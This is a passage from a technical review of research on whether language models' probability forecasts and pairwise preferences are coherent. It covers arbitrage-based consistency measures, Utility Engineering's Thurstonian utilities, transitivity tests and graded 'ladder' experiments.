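Asking about a date even further ahead had no such clear effect once the date was years away. The average profit was 0.0080 when the team asked about a single trading day two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten. All three are more than three times the next-day figure, but these prompts also had extra instructions about what to assume if the stock stopped trading.

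#### Linked and dispersed questions

Some of the rise from joint events is automatic, because adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit.

To remove this artifact, the team compared sets of equal size. In the two-stock version, every set has eight events: the four possible ranges for stock A and four joint events. In a *linked* set, the joint events combine one range for stock A with each of the four ranges for stock B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that one range. In a *dispersed* set, each joint event concerns a different range for stock A, so its probability can't exceed that of its range but doesn't have to equal it.

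Linked sets had a higher average profit than unlinked ones, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days. Both kinds of set had the same number of events, so that can't explain the difference.

The sets still differ in how much they require, because a linked set adds an equation that the probabilities must satisfy. Under the team's usual procedure, each question goes to a separate conversation, so the model has no information about which kind of set its answer will end up in. The result therefore shows that close links expose more of the errors in the model's answers, not that they make the answers worse. A forecaster that added small random errors to coherent probabilities would also tend to do worse on the linked sets, and how much worse would be a useful baseline.

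#### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

The largest effects came from changes that did not alter the events being forecast. The team added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and some raised the profit about tenfold. The most harmful were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent. Since that remark is nearly neutral, the result suggests that some of the harm comes from adding any irrelevant sentence and the rest from the sentence's content.

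A number like 70% could do this by pulling a model's answers toward it. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event a probability of 0.3 and its opposite 0.7, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02. That is about ten times the model's usual average, even though the shift would be hard to notice in either answer.

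Useful information didn't reliably make the answers more coherent either. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but instructions to count those frequencies and then adjust them by judgment made the answers much less coherent, as did a news headline about the company. A headline may well improve a forecast, but a model that interprets it separately in each of 14 conversations can give answers that are inconsistent with one another.

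#### Repeated runs and joint questions

Averaging several runs removed little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its contradictions were therefore mostly the same from run to run, rather than the result of random variation.

Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit far more, almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The model could apply the rules of probability to this list when it saw all the events together, but in separate conversations it had nothing to compare its answers with. Asking about only an event and its opposite together also helped, while pairing events with weaker logical relations made the answers less coherent. It is not yet known whether the method works for hundreds of events, or for links that are harder to spot than those between ranges of one number.

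### Ten checks on real-world events

Stock returns make the logic easy to control, but people also ask models about elections, wars and inventions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for such cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a model forecasts or plays a game better than any person, nobody may be able to tell whether a particular answer is right, but if its answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 contradicted themselves even on simple checks, such as asking about an event and its opposite.

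That study used a different, improvised measure for each check, so its scores were hard to combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a common unit. This is also a guaranteed betting profit, but the opponent trades with a *logarithmic market maker*, a bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. An opponent who moves the price of a ticket from q to r gains ln r − ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Because the prices move, the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes.

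If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, the opponent earns the most by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, for a profit of about 0.010 whether or not it rains. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, so these answers only just fail. With capped stakes and fixed prices, the same answers give an arbitrage profit of 0.05, about 24 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B. A model could therefore pass nearly every check at the 0.01 threshold and still show the kind of incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured.

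The logarithmic measure gives more weight to inconsistencies near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, and each gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05 with capped stakes. The logarithmic profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The extra weight makes sense if the difference between a 1 and an 11 percent chance of disaster matters more than the difference between a 50 and a 60 percent chance of a coin landing heads.

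The team built the checks from prediction-market questions and news articles, and added a set about events up to 2028. The table gives the share of checks that two models failed. Both models reasoned before answering.

| What coherence requires | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, events up to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 37% |
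| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| P(A and B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| P(A or B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| The same rule for three events in a row | 30% | 54% | 65% |
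| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 47% | 45% | 35% |

Rules about conditional probability were among the hardest in two of the three columns, and the rule that splits "A or B" into two parts was hard in all three. The easiest rules were inequalities, partly because an inequality accepts a whole range of answers, while an equation accepts only those within the threshold. We can't tell from the percentages which rules demand the most reasoning without knowing how often a forecaster that answers at random would fail each one.

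Some checks were also better than others at identifying accurate forecasters. Across models, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. A single simple check is therefore a poor measure of forecasting ability. Across all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was only slightly more informative than the exam.

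### Training and repair

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model becomes more coherent when it learns to forecast better. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities. They then ran the ten checks on the questions about events up to 2028.

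The average logarithmic profit fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a drop of 15 percent. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error that a good forecaster might make, fell by 4 percent. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44 and 19 percent, but the ten results in its table average to the smaller figures.

The average also combines a 75 percent fall in violations of the rule for "A and B" with a 46 percent rise in violations of the rule for an event and its opposite. The training scored each answer separately, so it never directly penalized a contradiction between two answers. The results suggest that better forecasting improves coherence on some rules but not all, though they come from a single model compared before and after training.

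A calibrated forecaster, whose 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time, may still be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of improving calibration left violations of logical structure unchanged. The models they tested were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time.

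Another approach is to repair the answers afterward. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the coherent prices that a profit-seeking opponent would set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but neither consistency on other rules nor accuracy reliably improved.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with access to news search. For each question, they generated a cluster of related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold. They then trained a smaller model to revise the cluster's forecasts after reading all of them and the reasoning for each. Violations fell by 82 to 90 percent and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7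 percent.

Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. The theorem about squared distance guarantees an improvement for the cluster as a whole, whereas the study scored only the original question in each cluster. Having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. Forecasts can therefore easily be made perfectly coherent after the fact, and coherence alone is little evidence of how good the underlying forecaster is.

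Averaging ten runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster reduced violations by 42 to 53 percent, a much larger reduction than Andrews and Sarkar found with GPT-OSS-120B. One likely reason is that a forecaster that searches for news and reasons at length varies more between runs than a model reading the same 60 numbers. The share of incoherence that comes from random variation seems to depend on the task and system, so each test should measure it.

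### Varying the model and the difficulty together

A few newer studies compare several models on more than one kind of question. Their results don't support the idea that stronger models become coherent on every kind.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on two kinds of probability question. In the easier kind, a model fails if it rates "A and B" as more probable than A. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 5 percent of these, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed none. The harder kind tests whether a model's probabilities move in the right direction as a stated amount increases. The same three models gave reversed answers in 29, 33 and 29 percent of cases, respectively. A test with only the easier questions would therefore suggest that larger models stop making these errors, but the harder questions show no trend with size. Some of the reversals may be factual mistakes rather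 than incoherence, because the right direction follows from logic only when one event includes the other.

The strongest models still differ widely in how well they follow some probability rules. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on whether their P(A) equals the weighted average of their P(A if B) and P(A if not B), and their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. The persistent violations were tied to particular questions and unrelated to how long the models reasoned. They were also a sign that the answers were wrong.

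Dragonevskiy measured the arbitrage profit an opponent could make against Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using factual claims instead of forecasts. Within a single question format, the typical profit was close to zero for the two larger models. When the opponent could bet on the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.151 for the smallest model, 0.021 for the middle one and 0.064 for the largest.

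The largest model's contradictions were concentrated in particular subjects. The median profit from betting against it was zero for claims about capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for claims about which mountain is higher and 0.48 for claims about which river is longer. Dragonevskiy attributes this to facts the model isn't sure of. The 3-billion-parameter model scored almost zero on every subject, but this doesn't show that it knew more, because a model can also look coherent by giving uniform answers that carry little information about the facts. These models are far smaller than current frontier systems.

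Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason why size alone might not fix such contradictions. Suppose half the writers in a model's training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of, say, 0.7 when the question is in one style and 0.3 when it is in the other. An opponent can sell the model a ticket at 0.7 and buy one from it at 0.3, profiting whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would only improve the predictions of the text. But the argument applies only to training that rewards prediction alone. Dragonevskiy also trained models with a penalty for exploitable answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the average profit from differences between formats to about a third of its level under ordinary training.

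The fullest grid so far, in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), measures the accuracy of 28 models' forecasts at several distances into the future. The models forecast quantities such as population and treasury in a simulated strategy game, each giving a range of possible values with probabilities. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest distance and −0.42 at the longest, so more capable models tended to do better on the nearest forecasts and worse on the most distant ones.

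The reversal happened because stronger models detected accelerating growth and extended it further, so they made larger errors when the growth collapsed. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics with accelerating growth, but 0.61 in series with steady growth and the same kind of collapse. The result also depended on how the team scored forecasts, since more capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game.

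These forecasts could be badly wrong and still perfectly coherent, so the reversal is not evidence about Dutch books. But the simulated game could supply the missing coherence test. It can generate worlds that no model has seen, and a tester could ask each of the 28 models about linked and dispersed sets of events at every distance, then calculate the arbitrage profit for each combination.

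## Preferences in pairwise tests of fixed difficulty

Unlike probabilities, which have to fit the logical relations between events, preferences only have to be consistent with one another. To test this consistency, a researcher collects many choices from a model and checks how well a single ranking explains them. *Utility Engineering*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025, did this for a large and varied set of outcomes and found that stronger models were more coherent on almost every measure. Many later studies reuse its method or dispute its conclusions.

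### From choices to utilities

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak," "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's." They showed a model two of these at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter. For most experiments, the team collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order.

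Each pair must be shown in both orders because models sometimes favor a letter. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The team concluded that always picking A indicates indifference in a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 preference, and doing so made the models' other choices easier to predict.

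Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the team asked about only some of them. It started with random pairs, estimated utilities from the answers, and then chose new pairs whose estimated utilities were close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. (With a smaller set, asking everything is feasible: *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios.)

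The utilities come from a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On each occasion the model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. If the two values vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

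P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69 percent of the time.

The team fitted the means and variances so that the predicted probabilities matched the observed choices as closely as possible. It then tested the fitted utilities on pairs held out from the fit. A prediction is correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean.

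### What changed with capability

The team tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, from very small Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured their capability by their scores on the MMLU exam.

Stronger models were more decisive, meaning that they chose the same outcome more consistently when a comparison was repeated or its options were reordered. They also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The share of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes that formed a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles.

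Fitted utilities also predicted stronger models' choices more accurately. The first version of *Utility Engineering* gives a correlation of −0.77 between a model's MMLU score and the error of its fitted utilities.

These three results are less independent than they look. The error measure is cross-entropy, which can't fall to zero if the model's choices vary. The lowest possible error is 0.67 if a model picks one outcome 60 percent of the time, and 0.33 if it picks that outcome 90 percent of the time. So the error tends to fall as models become more decisive. But the fall in cycles does show that the choices of stronger models are more consistent with one another, because a model that made a firm but arbitrary choice on every pair would still have cycles in about a quarter of triads.

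The fourth result is that the preferences of more capable models fit expected utility more closely. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.4 for a model and $0 has a utility of −0.2. A lottery with an equal chance of each should then have a utility of 0.1. The team estimated the utility of such lotteries from each model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The gap shrank as capability rose, including for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by probability. For these events, the correlation between the gap and MMLU scores was −0.68, so MMLU scores account for a little under half of the variation in the gap across models.

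This result is more demanding than the others. The distances between Thurstonian utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, not from how it treats risk, so the fitting procedure does not force a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its prizes.

The team also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but an ideal agent would always name its highest-utility option, except when options tie.

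### How spacing affects the cycle rate

A cycle rate depends on the options as well as on the model. Suppose a model has one underlying ranking, A over B over C, and makes each choice independently with some chance of error. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that it chooses correctly between A and B, B and C, and A and C. The triad is cyclic if only the last choice is wrong or only the last choice is right, so

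P(cycle) = p · q · (1 − r) + (1 − p) · (1 − q) · r

If the options are far apart, p and q might be 0.9 and r 0.99. The cycle rate is then 0.0081 + 0.0099, or 1.8 percent. If the options are close together, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the cycle rate is 0.108 + 0.112, or 22 percent, which is almost as high as for random choices. The models in these two cases could have the same kind of ranking and the same amount of noise.

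In the Thurstonian formula, choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the distance between options to the noise, so halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the distances. A stronger model that is half as noisy would therefore have fewer cycles on the same test. If the options were also half as far apart, it would have as many cycles as the weaker model had on the original test.

The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include a global catastrophe, a gift of $500,000 and a gift of $10, so many of the comparisons are easy. A model could get a cycle rate below 1 percent even if it could only sort the outcomes into five equal tiers. It would always choose an outcome from a higher tier, and flip a coin between two from the same tier. It could form a cycle only if all three outcomes were in one tier, which happens in 3.9 percent of random triads, and it would do so in a quarter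 of those, for an overall cycle rate of 0.98 percent.

The other measures would also look good. About 80 percent of pairs contain outcomes from different tiers, and fitted utilities would predict those perfectly and the rest half the time, for an accuracy of about 90 percent. Two rankings with the same five tiers but a random order within each would have a correlation of 0.96. This matters for the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, which changed the language, wording or labels of the questions, or placed them among long software logs, and compared each model's utilities across the versions. The correlations were high for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They show that the broad order survives these changes, but they are weak evidence about choices between outcomes ranked close together.

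The five-tier model is only an illustration, and real models probably make finer distinctions. The calculation also assumes that every triad is equally likely to be sampled. If the sample contained only pairs that the team had asked about, it would overrepresent close comparisons, and a rate below 1 percent would be more impressive.

### Ten Llama models and closely spaced gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used options that were much closer together. Its five sets of five gambles came from experiments on people. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average payoffs of neighboring gambles in that set differ by 6 to 13 cents.

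Such sets can produce cyclic preferences. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer the larger prize in each neighboring pair, but may prefer the better chance of winning when choosing between the first and last gambles, because their probabilities differ noticeably.

The team tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were chat or "instruct" versions with further training to answer users. The team gave each model every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 trials in all.

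Counting cycles would have mixed up two different things here. A model that chooses differently on different occasions isn't necessarily irrational, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also points out. So Song and colleagues tested the underlying choice probabilities against two definitions of transitivity that allow for variation:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time.
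- The *mixture model*: every answer comes from some transitive ranking, but the ranking may change from one answer to the next. For any three options, this requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) to be at most 1.

The following invented cases show how these definitions differ from a cycle count.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic triads | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
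|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.8% | Holds | Holds |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 22% | Holds | Holds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | Holds | Holds |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28% | Fails | Holds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 33% | Holds | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 73% | Fails | Fails |

With only 20 answers per pair, the true probabilities are uncertain, so the team calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well a transitive model and an unconstrained one predict the observed answers. They treated a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

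Only 11 of 600 tests showed a violation, and 10 of those violations were of the mixture model. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including 7 from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The format also seemed to matter, as 6 of the 11 occurred when the prize had a dollar sign and the chance of winning was written as a percentage.

The third row of the table is a reason for caution about taking this as evidence of transitivity on close options. A model that flips a coin on every pair satisfies both definitions. So does a model that always picks the first gamble, once its answers are averaged over both orders. *Utility Engineering* would give both models a cycle rate of 25 percent, the worst score that random choice produces.

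This may be why the base models had no violations. Song and colleagues suggest that further training made the chat and instruct models' answers more variable, but the base models may instead have chosen almost at random, and only a model with definite preferences can show definite intransitivity. Answers near 50–50 fit the mixture model particularly well, and the base models' results consistently favored it. The study is therefore better evidence that strong, systematic cycles were rare in these models than that the models had a stable ranking of the gambles.

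The opposite problem arises when a single ranking fits the data well but not perfectly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more intransitivity in seven open-weight models than one noisy ranking would produce. However, they assumed equal noise for every option, whereas the Thurstonian model allows the noise to differ between options.

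### The same kind of test on newer models

The 2025 results show a strong trend across models on one fixed set of comparisons. The strongest models tested are now old, and there is less room for a trend among newer ones.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved in different religions, countries and animal species. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6 percent, and each of the seven models averaged between 93.4 and 95.6 percent. The topic made about three times as much difference as the model, with an average of 98.6 percent for religions and 92.1 percent for policies.

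Within the same group, their utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, a finer distinction than the five-tier model could make. But the numbers were written in the options, so the model being tested only had to compare them.

A trend does appear across a wider range of models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Many models were close to the maximum MMLU score, so the team measured capability with a newer index, on which the models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. But several models strongly favored one position. Because the options were in random order, this bias would look like random choice, and part of the trend could come from stronger models having less of it. The comparisons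 were also often easy, since the questions came from different categories and a model typically had an implied 97 percent chance of choosing its favorite category over its least favorite.

A model can rank outcomes coherently in a test without acting on that ranking elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome over that done for a low-utility one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their best raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. An agent that maximized its fitted utility would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highest, at least if it believed the offer and could do better work.

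All these studies compare models without systematically making the options closer in value. Doing so requires options whose correct order is known even when they are nearly equal, such as graded versions of a single outcome.

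## Preferences under harder tests

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote graded versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and checked whether models consistently favor the better versions. Chawla and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking can explain a model's inconsistent choices, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for the outcomes they prefer.

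### Seven-step ladders

A ladder is seven versions of one outcome, ordered from least to most desirable, that differ in a single quality. The original outcome is in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders. Its instructions gave the example of going from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one, and ruled out going from one generator to five. The team also left out cash amounts. As a result, a model usually can't find the better option just by comparing two numbers.

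GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders in three ways. First, it chose between every pair of steps, shown in both orders, and a ladder passed if at least 95 percent of the choices matched the intended ranking. 123 ladders passed. Second, it sorted the seven shuffled steps of each ladder, and got 109 ladders exactly right. Third, it judged whether each step up changed only the intended quality. This check was the weakest, because only nine ladders got a clean verdict on every step. The team dropped 22 ladders with strong evidence of a fault and kept 115 with inconclusive verdicts. One hundred ladders remained after all three checks.

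The main test compares every step of a ladder with 30 fixed statements on other topics. The model makes each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, and its win rate is the share of answers that pick the ladder's version. The seven win rates against one statement form a curve, which passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that pass. A curve of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 passes, but it would fail if the sixth value were 0.95.

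Across 16 configurations of ten models, scores averaged 59.5 percent and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Yet when 15 of these configurations compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. So the models could nearly always tell which version was better, but often failed to apply that order when they compared each version with something else.

This can produce a preference cycle, and so a money pump, if a model chooses a good bicycle over a fair one, the fair one over a month of free lunches, and the lunches over the good bicycle. A curve can also fail without a cycle. For example, if the probability of choosing the bicycle falls from 1 to 0.95, the model still chooses it nearly every time.

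Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighboring steps may be too alike for a model to tell apart, but this is unlikely to explain most of the failures. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose correctly in 99.0 percent of direct comparisons. Even if all its errors were on neighboring steps, it would have ordered 96.5 percent of neighboring pairs correctly, but only 41.3 percent of its curves passed. Still, a model may correctly pick the slightly better of two versions even when the difference is too small to affect how it compares them with an unrelated statement.

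### What the ladder score rewards

A model that ignored the steps would get a perfect score, because a flat curve never falls. A model that always picked the first option would too, because its win rate would be 0.5 at every step. A model whose win rate at each step was randomly 0 or 1 would pass only 6 percent of the time.

To check for this, the team tested whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend. On average, 77.2 percent did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1 percent with reasoning, but only 58.0 percent of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest rate of all. So at least 22 percent of its curves passed the monotonicity test without a significant upward trend. The team describes its average curves as "notably flat."

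If curves had to both pass and have a significant trend, Nemotron-3-Super without reasoning would score higher than Opus 4.6 with reasoning, even though its monotonicity score is 8 points lower. The published figures don't show exactly how many curves did both, but the share must be between 62 and 72 percent for Nemotron and between 38 and 58 percent for Opus.

A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, however. Someone might prefer even the weakest version of a peace agreement to a free coffee mug, and would be right to choose the agreement at every step. Such a comparison is too easy to reveal anything about the order of the steps. The test would be more informative if the team chose statements that each model ranks in the middle of the ladder.

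The score also penalizes small dips heavily. If a model's true chance of choosing the ladder's version rose from 0.5 at one step to 0.6 at the next, 20 independent answers at each step would still show a dip about one time in five. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's answers, to zero. They also found that the best-fitting steadily rising or falling curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates on average, which means many of the failures were departures from a mostly regular pattern.

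In a further test, the step number helped to predict choices held out of the analysis for 95.1 percent of the combinations of model and ladder. The models were clearly responding to the quality that varied, even where their curves had dips. A similar overall trend beneath the dips may explain why Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities rise almost perfectly with the number of lives saved. A fitted utility pools many comparisons, so dips in individual ones can average out.

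The lowest score, 10.1 percent, is not comparable with the rest. It belongs to a base version of GLM-4.5, for which the team calculated win rates from the model's probability for each answer instead of counting its choices. This method very rarely produces exact ties, and even a tiny dip between two nearly equal values makes a curve fail. Without this model, the average is 62.8 percent and the lowest score is 25.3 percent.

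### The effect of reasoning

The GPT-5.4 models scored much higher when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, gained 33 points, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 20 and the full GPT-5.4 gained 17. With reasoning, Nano scored higher than either larger model did without it. The table gives the results for the six models tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant upward trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
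|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Outside the GPT-5.4 family, the effect was small for two models and negative for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. The team capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning and at 3,000 for the others, so the two groups may not have reasoned at similar length.

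Significant trends became rarer with reasoning in all six models, so some of the gain in monotonicity could come from flatter curves. At least part of Nano's gain must be real, because the share of its curves that both passed the monotonicity test and had a significant trend rose from at most 25 percent without reasoning to at least 35 percent with it. The figures for Mini and the full GPT-5.4 aren't enough to tell whether this share also rose for them.

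Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an order that a model has already learned but doesn't create one where none exists. They note that reasoning helped least on the topics with the lowest scores. For GPT-5.4, the score rose from 56 to 90 percent on life and species but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. The religion result is weak evidence, however, because only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion, and the rise from 7 to 10 percent amounts to one of its 30 curves.

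Reasoning can also strengthen a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models and estimated how strongly each favored an option because of its position. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model began to favor the other position. Reasoning also generally made choices more predictable, but more predictable choices do not always depend more on the options themselves.

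### Noise around a single ranking

If a model prefers the better of two steps when it sees them together, any dip between them breaks a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 80 and 70 percent, for example, the model must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The weak version requires only 50 percent.

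The strong rule follows if every option has a fixed score and the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. When A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. It is therefore at least as large as either of them, so the model should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C.

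Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with 50 items each. Models had to say which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For each set of three items, they calculated how far the third rate fell short of what the rule requires. For example, rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give a shortfall of 0.2. They then averaged the shortfall over all sets, counting sets that obeyed the rule as zero.

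Random variation produces some shortfall even if a model has a single ranking, because each rate comes from a limited number of answers. To find out how much, the team built a null model, which shows what the results would look like if noise around one ranking were the only cause. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, and use it in place of the item's unknown score.
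2. Fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, provided that a larger gap never lowers the probability.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from these probabilities, and calculate the average shortfall in each.

The real shortfalls were larger than this noise could explain in nearly all cases.

Pooling answers to different prompts could also create violations. If a model ranked the options consistently within each wording but differently between wordings, its pooled answers might not fit any single ranking. The team used four wordings of each task, showed each pair in both orders, and labeled the options with random letters. They then repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Every model still had a larger shortfall than its null model predicted, on every task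 and in every combination.

The average excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. It was 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B on the same dilemmas. These averages include many sets of three with no shortfall, so some individual violations were much larger.

#### Unequal noise

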